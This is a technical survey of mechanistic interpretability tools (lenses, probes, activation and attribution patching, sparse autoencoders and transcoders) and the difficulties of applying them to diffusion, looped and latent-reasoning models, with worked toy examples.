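# Circuit discovery and activation decoding in diffusion, looped and latent-reasoning models

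## What are iterative refinement models, and which tools are used to look inside networks?

An iterative refinement model is a neural network that produces its output by updating a state over several iterations, usually with the same weights each time. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture is left. Some newer language models also work iteratively. One kind fills in a masked text over many rounds, another sends its hidden vectors through the same layers several times before producing each word, and a third feeds hidden vectors back to itself in place of written reasoning.

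Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations, not only its inputs and outputs. Researchers developed its methods mostly on causal transformers, the networks behind ordinary chatbots. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that transformers suit this work because they consist of separate modules and because those modules pass information along by addition.

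### The ordinary causal transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

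$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. At layer $\ell$, $h_\ell$ is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts up to that layer, so a researcher can examine how much any one component contributed. Real models also rescale the vector along the way, but Barez and colleagues omit this from the notation, reasoning that neighbouring weights can absorb most of the effect.

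An attention part contains several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over positions, takes a weighted average of information from them and adds the result to the stream. In a causal transformer, these weights cover only the position itself and earlier ones. The MLP widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down. The output layer, a matrix $W_U$, converts the stream after the last layer into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

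An ordinary language model picks a token after each run, appends it to the text and runs again, so it also runs the same network hundreds of times to write a paragraph. But later runs never revise that token, and each layer runs only once per position within a run. In an iterative refinement model, the repeated runs contribute to the same output.

### Refining an image or a text

Image diffusion models learn from pictures to which the developers have added a known amount of random noise, and the training task is to predict the noise. Generation goes the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and takes $T$ steps of the form

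$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $c$ is the encoded text prompt, and $z$ is a little fresh noise, which some samplers leave out. The numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from a fixed schedule. In Stable Diffusion, $x$ is a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns it into pixels at the end. The network receives the step number $t$ as an input, so the same weights can compute different things at high and low noise. Each step runs a full stack of layers but passes only $x$ to the next step, so the network's internal activations are computed afresh each time.

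Masked diffusion language models do something similar with words, using masks in place of noise. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It starts from a fully masked answer. At every step the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. If $t$ is the masked share before the step and $s$ the share after it, the rule for each masked position $i$ is

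$$x_s^i = \begin{cases} \text{mask} & \text{with probability } s/t \\ \text{a token from } p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t) & \text{with probability } 1 - s/t \end{cases}$$

*LLaDA-V* (2025), a paper on a version of the model that takes images, states explicitly that positions already holding a token keep it. Suppose the answer has 100 positions and the model takes four equal steps. In the first step, it predicts all 100 tokens and keeps about 25. In the second, it predicts the remaining 75 again and keeps about 25 of those, and so on. The rule is to choose at random which predictions to keep, but Nie and colleagues also tried masking the least confident ones again and found that this works well.

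LLaDA's network is much like an ordinary transformer. The one large difference is that it has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other, including those to its right. Its only input is the partly masked text, without a step number. Dream, the other model that interpretability researchers use most, starts from the weights of an ordinary language model. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that it has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, and that its developers trained it on 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code.

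### Running the same layers again

A looped model is a transformer that applies a block of layers repeatedly before giving an output. The simplest design loops everything. If $M$ stands for the whole stack of layers, the update is

$$h^{(t)} = M\big(h^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)$$

and the output layer reads the result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built the Ouro models on this pattern and trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs them four times for each token. Its smaller relative Ouro-1.4B has 24. The larger model in fact came out of the smaller one: the developers doubled the stack partway through and went on training, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) recounts.

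Ouro's output layer makes a prediction at the end of every loop, and each prediction enters the training loss, so the output layer learns to decode the state even after loop 1. A small exit gate beside the output layer computes a probability of stopping from the current state, and the model can stop at the first loop where the accumulated probability passes a chosen threshold. The exit probabilities also weight the loss. Zhu and colleagues explain that without a further term to spread these probabilities out, training moves them all onto the last loop, because late loops get more training signal, improve, and are then given still more weight.

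Huginn, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, loops only its middle. Two opening layers (the prelude $P$) process the input once, a core $R$ of four layers repeats $r$ times, and two closing layers (the coda $C$) produce the output $p$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

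The state $s_0$ is random noise, so all information about the text comes from $e$, which the model injects again at every repetition. It joins $e$ to the current state, and a learned matrix maps the double-length vector back to the normal width of 5,280 numbers. Geiping and colleagues justify this by comparison with gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function in small steps, where each step needs the data as well as the current guess. They argue that if the input came in only at the start, the process could not settle stably on a solution that depends on it. Huginn also rescales its residual stream after each addition, so the stream is not quite the plain sum of the ordinary transformer.

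Huginn's designers call it a recurrent-depth model because its number of repetitions can vary. In training, they drew this number at random for each batch, with an average of 32, and backpropagated through only the last eight repetitions. They applied the loss only to the final output, so it does not require the intermediate states to be decodable.

Geiping and colleagues tried feeding the current repetition number to the core, much as image generators are given the denoising step, but the resulting models could not extrapolate. Adding fresh noise at each repetition, as diffusion samplers do, did not help in their preliminary experiments either.

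These models run more layers than they store. Huginn stores eight layers, but at 32 repetitions a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw the model as an unrolled graph, which is one long chain with a separate node for each time a core layer runs. Each application of a shared layer in this graph counts as a virtual layer. By this count, Ouro-2.6B has 48 × 4 = 192 virtual layers, and Huginn has 68 at the 16 repetitions that Wang and Reid (2026) used in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

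Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found that on synthetic tasks such as addition, a model that loops $k$ layers $L$ times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with $kL$ layers and far better than one with $k$ layers. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models of up to a billion parameters with up to 32 loops, and found that the gains flattened and in some runs reversed as the number of loops grew. They recovered part of the benefit by giving each loop its own small correction on top of the shared weights, so the iterations no longer compute exactly the same function.

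### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Many language models work through a problem in words before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. A latent-reasoning model skips the words. In Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced, the model reads a question and then enters a latent mode. It takes the hidden state of the last layer at the current position and uses it directly as the input at the next position, where an ordinary model would put the embedding of a chosen word. If $E_t$ is the sequence of input vectors up to position $t$ and $h_t$ the last hidden state there, one latent step is

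$$E_{t+1} = [\,E_t,\; h_t\,], \qquad h_t = \mathrm{Transformer}(E_t)_t$$

After a fixed number of latent steps, the model returns to producing words. Hao and colleagues first train it on worked solutions in words, then in stages, each replacing one more written step with one or more latent steps. Only the remaining text counts in the loss, so training optimises the latent vectors to help predict that text, rather than to summarise the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues note that the output layer has no defined meaning during latent mode, though a researcher can still apply it to the vectors and inspect the result.

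CODI uses the same basic loop but is trained differently. According to *CODI* (2025), a single model learns a teacher task, reasoning in words, alongside a student task, reasoning in latent vectors. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden activation at a key token towards the teacher's. Researchers usually study the two methods on fairly small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, compares them on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

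### Recurrence of another kind

State-space models such as Mamba also update a state repeatedly with the same weights, but they fall outside the subject here because their recurrence runs along the text, with each update taking in a new token. The state after token $n$ depends on that token and on the state after token $n-1$, roughly $s_n = A_n s_{n-1} + B_n x_n$, so it works as a memory of what came before. Geiping and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their model as recurrent "in depth rather than time".

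Coconut and CODI are borderline cases. Each latent step occupies a new position in the sequence, and earlier positions stay available to attention. But no new text arrives during those steps, and they all contribute to the one answer that follows, so they count as refinement. Ekbote and colleagues also study a hybrid, the parallel loop transformer, in which a loop receives the current token's embedding together with the previous loop's state from the *preceding* token. It mixes depth and time to make generation faster.

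### Reading a state: lenses and probes

The logit lens is the simplest of the tools. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020. In an ordinary transformer the final scores come from the state at layer $\ell$ plus all the updates that later layers add. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put it, the logit lens sets those later updates to zero and applies the output layer at once:

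$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B and should continue with C. The lens might show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and in first place by the last layer.

It does not always work so neatly, even on ordinary models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21. One cause is that layers differ in how they represent the same information, while the output layer fits only the last one. Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front:

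$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output, while the model itself stays fixed. On the same GPT-Neo model, the tuned lens produced sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens had failed. However, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final answer, it tends to show that answer, and Barez and colleagues report that it misses intermediate steps more often than the logit lens does. The newer Jacobian lens replaces the trained correction with the model's own average linear response.

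A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

For instance, a probe might predict from the state at layer 10 whether the current word is a noun. The function $g$ is typically a softmax for categories and the identity for numbers. High accuracy can mislead because the probe may have memorised its examples, so the usual check is to compare it with a second probe trained on random labels. Passing this check shows only that the state contains the information, which later layers may never use. The same limit applies to information found with a lens.

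### Changing a state: activation patching and circuits

To find out what the network uses, one has to interfere with it. Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This is the clean input. In the corrupted input Mary gives the drink, and the answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs the clean input again with the activation of one component $S$ replaced by its value $\tilde h_S$ from the corrupted run. The importance of the component is the change in some measure $m$ of the output, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John":

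$$\text{effect}(S) = m\big(f(x)\big) - m\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

If replacing a single attention head's activation with its value from the corrupted run sharply reduces the preference for "Mary", that head matters for the behaviour. Each patch requires a separate run of the model, so people often use attribution patching, which estimates every component's effect at once from gradients.

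The components that matter and the connections between them form a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph, a diagram in which nodes are components and arrows show which output feeds which input. The arrows never lead back to an earlier node. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads and performs the task with Mary and John, called indirect object identification, while a circuit for a simpler case has only two heads.

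The induction circuit continues A B C A B with C. Researchers first worked it out in a toy transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also carries the information that B came before it. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the second B attends strongly to positions that carry this information, and so raises the score of C as the next token. Patching can test this account. In the corrupted input A E C A B, the token before C is E. If we patch the previous-token head's output at C from this run into the clean run, the position of C carries the information that E came before it. The induction head then has no match for B, and the score of C should drop.

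Removing a good circuit damages the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the circuit can reproduce that behaviour when everything outside it carries corrupted values. Few circuits outside toy models meet both conditions while staying small. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the behaviour, and they name redundant pathways as one reason the share is not higher.

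### Finding better units: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and MLPs are large units, and single neurons are awkward ones, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for something cleaner. It is a separate small network that takes an activation $h$, rewrites it as a long list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from the list:

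$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps the number of active features low. A common variant drops the second part and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, often many times larger than the width of the residual stream. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most. A primer by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, includes the example of a feature that responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

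Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which simple classifiers on the raw activations detected known concepts better than SAE features did, and prompting steered models towards a topic better than SAEs did. They conclude that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. That conclusion seems fair, and it fits most uses of SAEs in iterative models, where researchers rarely know beforehand what a given iteration represents.

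An SAE describes one activation at one place. A transcoder describes a computation. It has the same form, but it takes the *input* of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's *output*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{out}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

One feature might become active when the stream holds the name of a French city, and then add "France" to it. Because each feature's input and output directions are known, a researcher can compute how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one, and draw a circuit whose nodes are concepts. The circuit describes the model only as well as the transcoders imitate its MLPs. Barez and colleagues cite a test on an 18-layer model in which replacing every MLP with an elaborate form of transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half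 of the prompts.

### One layer, many runs

Researchers built all of these tools for networks in which each component runs once per token. The $\ell$ in the formulas stands for a place in the network, which in an ordinary transformer has one activation per token, so "the output of layer 20" identifies a single vector for each token. In Ouro it could mean any of four vectors, one for each loop. A core layer in Huginn produces 32 at the usual setting, and a layer in a diffusion model produces a new one at every denoising step. Wang and Reid point out that a standard activation recorder attached to a looped model keeps only the vector from the last iteration, overwriting the others without warning.

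## What do these tools assume, and what changes when a component runs many times?

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so it quickly comes to require a lot of compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. An iterative refinement model produces a new set of activations at every iteration. Circuit searches therefore usually start with attribution patching, which makes its own assumptions.

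### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method, and patches from the clean run into the corrupted one, the reverse of the example with Mary and John. Write $m(a)$ for the metric when the corrupted run continues with one activation set to $a$. The patch moves that activation from $a_{\text{corr}}$ to $a_{\text{clean}}$. If $m$ is close to a straight line between the two values, then

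$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

For a vector, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. One forward pass on the clean input gives all the clean activations, a second on the corrupted input the corrupted ones, and one backward pass the gradients. Scoring each component then takes almost no further computation. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

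Linear estimates of patching effects tend to become less accurate as the change being estimated gets larger. On GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched real patching well for the outputs of single heads, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Replacing the whole stream is a large change relative to the stream's own size, which matters because each layer rescales the stream before reading it. This is a concern for looped models, which pass a whole residual stream from one iteration to the next.

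Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, then

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature in $H$ comes mainly from the network's downstream response rather than from the patched component (for example, a neuron's own activation function). The full curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, with almost no correlation between the two. They tested ordinary models, but in the looped model Ouro-2.6B, a component in the first loop has at least 144 virtual layers downstream of it, so its score is probably less reliable than the same component's score in the last loop. To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang also compute the quadratic term, which takes one additional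 backward pass. A version that splits the patch into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Kramár and colleagues describe two cases in which an important component gets a score near zero. In the first, a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position, so a small change to the input has no effect while the full patch has a large one. In the second, a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either effect can then bring the score close to zero. To fix cancellation, they recompute the gradients with one layer blocked at a time, which takes one backward pass per layer. Ouro-2.6B would need 192 backward passes, counting virtual layers.

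### From components to edges

A circuit also needs the connections between components. In a transformer, a component's input is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it, so each earlier component $u$ has an edge to each later component $v$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient estimate to every edge and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Their patches carry corrupted values into the clean run. With $z_u$ for the clean output of $u$, $z'_u$ for the corrupted one, and $L$ for a loss such as the negative of the metric, the score is

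$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as before, whereas testing each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small by real patching needs 32,491 runs.

EAP only roughly estimates the effects of real patching. On a task about completing code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that its scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects and tended to be twice as large as those effects. On two of three tasks, EAP was still better than ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time by real patching, at recovering circuits that people had already worked out by hand. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP first and then running ACDC on what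 remains.

EAP also inherits the problem of flat gradients. If the loss happens to be level at the clean value of an activation, the edge scores zero, however much the loss changes further along. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, and $K$ is the number of points, their score (EAP-IG) is

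$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{K}(e - e')\right)$$

They use $K = 5$, which takes five forward and five backward passes, plus one forward pass for the corrupted activations. The clean activations need no extra pass, since the last of the five points is the clean input. The gain was largest on subject-verb agreement, where plain EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. On the task with Mary and John, the gradient methods recovered only about 60 percent of the model's performance, while a circuit found by actual patching quickly passed 80 percent.

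### What the ordinary transformer supplies for free

Syed and colleagues state that they treat a language model as a directed graph without cycles. The other assumptions usually go unstated because an ordinary transformer meets them when it predicts a single next token. The table shows which assumptions each kind of iterative model meets.

| Assumption | Image diffusion | Masked diffusion language model | Looped model | Latent-reasoning model |
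|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles, one node per component | Only with a node for each denoising step | Only with a node for each denoising step | Only with a node for each loop | Only with a node for each latent step |
| Information flows only to later tokens | No, image positions have no such order | No, every position attends to every other | Yes in Ouro and Huginn | Yes, latent steps occupy later positions |
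| One output, read once | The picture comes at the end, but each step also gives a noise estimate | Different words become final at different steps | Huginn: yes. Ouro: a prediction after every loop | The answer follows the latent steps, which have no defined output |
| One distribution of activations per layer | Varies with the noise level | Varies with the share of masks | Can vary from loop to loop | Can vary from step to step |
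| Differentiable steps | Yes, once the random noise is fixed | No, the model chooses tokens and masks | Yes, for a fixed number of loops | Yes, until the model writes a word |
| Comparable clean and corrupted runs | Need the same starting noise | Need the same positions masked at each step | Need the same number of loops, and in Huginn the same starting noise | Need the same number of latent steps |

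The row on distributions matters most for trained tools, such as a tuned lens, a probe or an SAE, because they are trained on a sample of activations. If a researcher collects "layer 20" activations from Ouro without separating the loops, the training set mixes as many as four distributions. A probe trained only on loop 4 may fail on loop 1 even though the information is present there.

Clean and corrupted runs are hardest to compare in masked diffusion models. Suppose the clean run fills in position 7 at the first step, while the corrupted run fills in position 12. At the second step, position 7 holds a word in the clean run and a mask in the corrupted run. Copying the activation at position 7 from one run to the other would then change both the fact under study and whether the position has a word yet. Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and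 colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that different corrupted prompts for the same task lead to different circuits. It proposes looking for what the gradients have in common across paraphrases instead of using corrupted prompts, but tests this only on GPT-2 small and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

### Unrolling and what it costs

Unrolling solves the problem in the first row of the table, because the arrows between virtual layers point only forward. Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that presents a looped model as one long list of virtual layers. In Ouro, the virtual layer number is 48 × loop + layer, with both counted from zero, and each entry in the list records an activation only on its own turn. They also describe three mistakes that corrupt the results without any error message. The first is that Huginn's code runs some repetitions without tracking gradients. If the user passes a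 plain number of steps, it runs all of them this way, and every derivative through the loop is exactly zero. The second is leaving the seed unfixed, because Huginn starts from random noise and two runs on the same text will differ. The third is using gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. The recomputation runs the layers again and upsets the count used to tell one application from another. Wang and Reid therefore keep checkpointing switched off, even though saving memory would be especially useful when unrolling.

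The number of possible edges grows quickly with the number of iterations. If 100 components run in a fixed order and each has an edge to every later one, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible edges. Unrolling them over four iterations gives 400 nodes and 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 possible edges, about sixteen times as many. At 32 iterations there are more than five million. These counts apply if each output travels along the residual stream into all later iterations. In an image diffusion model, only $x$ passes between steps, so components in different steps have no direct edges, and four steps give 4 × 4,950 = 19,800 edges plus the links through $x$.

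Each run also takes longer. With $R$ iterations, real patching has $R$ times as many nodes to test, and each test runs through $R$ times as many layers, so the total work grows with $R^2$. For edges, it grows with roughly $R^3$, a factor of about 64 at four iterations. EAP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, so its advantage is largest here. But the backward pass needs stored activations from every iteration, and *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) notes that this memory grows in proportion to $R$. The iterations also cannot run in parallel, since each needs the previous state. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that a standard implementation also stores attention keys and values for every layer at every loop.

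The gradient may become useless for very long loops. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, ran a small Sudoku solver for over 1,000 iterations, equivalent to more than 40,000 layers. A gradient through that many layers is a product of many matrices, and Huang and colleagues warn that the result can be unstable. They avoid this in training by cutting the gradient at regular intervals, but a researcher who did the same when tracing effects would lose every effect that crosses a cut.

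Folding the circuit graph back to one node per component would avoid these difficulties, but it would hide the fact that the same weights can do different amounts of work each time they run. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a small looped model that follows a path through a graph. On one input the model advanced mainly one node per loop, and on another mainly two.

However, an unrolled graph also makes it easier to find meaningless differences between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five ordinary Pythia models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits contained different edges but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. Even repeated searches under the same conditions returned different edges. They conclude that a search picks one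 of many equivalent subgraphs. Unrolling gives the search several copies of each component to pick from, so finding a head's loop-2 copy in one circuit and its loop-3 copy in another is, by itself, weak evidence of two mechanisms.

### Patching one application or all of them

For a shared component $c$, "patch this component" can now mean two things. Let $c_1, \dots, c_R$ be its applications and $\tilde c_k$ the value of $c_k$ in the corrupted run. A researcher can replace a single application $c_k$, as in ordinary activation patching, or all of them jointly:

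$$\text{joint} = m\big(f(x)\big) - m\big(f(x_{[c_1 \leftarrow \tilde c_1,\, \dots,\, c_R \leftarrow \tilde c_R]})\big)$$

After a single patch in iteration 2, the component runs again on the altered state in iterations 3 and 4, where it may pass the damage on, make it worse or repair it. A joint patch prevents this by patching the component in every iteration. The single patch therefore measures how much the output depends on the component in that one iteration, while the joint patch measures how much it depends on the component overall. Two small examples with made-up numbers show how far these measurements can differ.

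In example (a), the state starts at $h = 0$, and each iteration halves it and adds the input:

$$h \leftarrow 0.5\,h + x$$

The clean input is $x = 2$ and the corrupted input is $x = 0$. The clean state goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, and the corrupted state stays at 0. The input enters four times, and each contribution is halved in every iteration that follows:

| Input enters at iteration | Contribution to the final state |
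|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

The four single effects add up to 3.75, the joint effect. Attribution patching gets all of them exactly right because the update is linear. The input does the same thing each time, so the different scores in the table don't indicate four different roles. The early applications score low only because later iterations shrink what they added. In a real model, a rise in scores towards the last iteration could have the same explanation.

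The scores add up here because the input does not depend on the state. Patching the state instead, by setting it to its corrupted value of 0 after iteration 1, 2, 3 or 4, gives effects of 0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and 3.75. These sum to 6.5, far more than the whole output, because the state after iteration 3, for example, already contains what iterations 1 and 2 contributed. Nanda's general rule is that attribution scores add up within a layer but not across layers. The applications of a shared component sit in different virtual layers, so summing their scores may not give the component's total importance.

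In example (b), the state starts at $s = 0$ and keeps the largest value seen so far:

$$s \leftarrow \max(s, r)$$

A shared component might supply $r = 1$ at each of four iterations, with the output being 1 if any iteration supplies a 1. Setting $r$ to 0 at any single iteration then has no effect, but setting it to 0 at all four changes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who patched one iteration at a time would wrongly conclude that the component is irrelevant. Wang and Reid found a milder version of this in Ouro, where later loops partly undid changes made in a single loop.

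Patching in Nanda's direction gives the opposite impression. If $r$ is 0 throughout the run, restoring it at any single iteration changes the output from 0 to 1, so each application is sufficient and none is necessary. Nanda describes the same pattern for circuits in which either A or B is enough. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run has no effect, while putting a clean value into the corrupted run shows that each suffices. When both A and B are needed, only the first kind of patch has an effect. Ordinary models also contain this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads take over when an earlier head fails. We should expect more of it in an iterative model, because every component runs again at the next iteration.

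Gradients do not fix the problem in example (b). At the second iteration, $s$ and $r$ are both 1, and the derivative of the maximum is undefined at a tie, so the software must follow a convention. If it splits the gradient evenly, the four applications receive scores of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. These happen to sum to the correct joint effect, but each is wrong as an estimate of the effect of a single patch. Zhang and Wang's correction does not help either, because it treats each component separately. They note that patching several components together adds a cross term for each pair, $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$, and that the number of passes needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

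A practical approach is to patch each component at each iteration separately, and also at all iterations together. With 100 components and four iterations, the separate patches take 400 runs and the joint patches add only 100. A large joint effect with small separate effects suggests redundancy across iterations, which separate patches alone cannot rule out.

### When the state settles

If a loop runs for long enough, the state may stop changing. It has then reached a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that the update maps to itself: $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. In that case, one can find out how the result depends on the input without unrolling anything. Differentiate both sides with respect to $x$, write $J$ for the Jacobian $\partial F / \partial h$ at the fixed point, and solve:

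$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = J\,\frac{dh^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dh^*}{dx} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

This is called implicit differentiation. In example (a), the fixed point satisfies $h^* = 0.5\,h^* + x$, so $h^* = 2x$. The Jacobian is 0.5, the inverse of $1 - 0.5$ is 2, and $\partial F/\partial x$ is 1, so the sensitivity is 2. Unrolling four iterations gives 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.875, which is already close to 2.

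When the loop converges, the inverse used in implicit differentiation equals the sum $I + J + J^2 + \dots$, with one term for each time the input entered, counted back from the end. Implicit differentiation returns only the total, which corresponds to changing the input at every iteration at once. Researchers therefore cannot use it to identify which iteration was responsible for the effect.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad build language models around this idea. Their Attractor Models run a solver until the state barely changes, so training memory does not grow with the number of iterations. To save computation, they drop the inverse and use only the first term of the sum. This approximation is evidently good enough for training, but using it for attribution would give a sensitivity of 1 in example (a), half the true value.

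The formula applies only if the state settles. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite earlier work in which the states of looped language models converged for the vast majority of tokens. But Huang and colleagues write that a state may also wander within a stable region or cycle through a small set of states, and still give correct answers. The formula can fail even when the state settles. In example (b), every $s$ of 1 or more is a fixed point, and above 1 the Jacobian is exactly 1, so the formula would have to invert $1 - 1$, which has no inverse. Which fixed point the loop reaches depends on the path it took, so the unrolled graph is still needed.

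### Where gradients stop

Gradient-based methods assume that a small change early on leads to a small change later. This assumption fails between the steps of a masked diffusion language model. Suppose the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" a score of 1.9 at some position, and keeps the higher-scoring token. A patch that lowers the score of "cat" by 0.05 doesn't change the text, but one that lowers it by 0.15 puts "dog" in its place, and all later steps receive a different sentence. The chosen token is constant as a function of the scores except where it switches, so its derivative is zero or undefined. A backward pass from the finished text therefore carries no gradient into earlier steps.

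Re-masking adds a second choice of this kind. When the model re-masks its least confident predictions, it ranks positions by confidence, and the ranking also stays the same under small changes until two positions suddenly swap. If it picks positions at random instead, the choice does not depend on the network's activations.

EAP-IG does not solve this problem. It needs inputs partway between clean and corrupted, and Hanna and colleagues note that these can exist only as embeddings, not as text. Within one denoising step, one can blend the embedding of a mask with that of a word, and researchers have run EAP-IG on Dream. But the model passes tokens from one step to the next, and tokens can't be blended.

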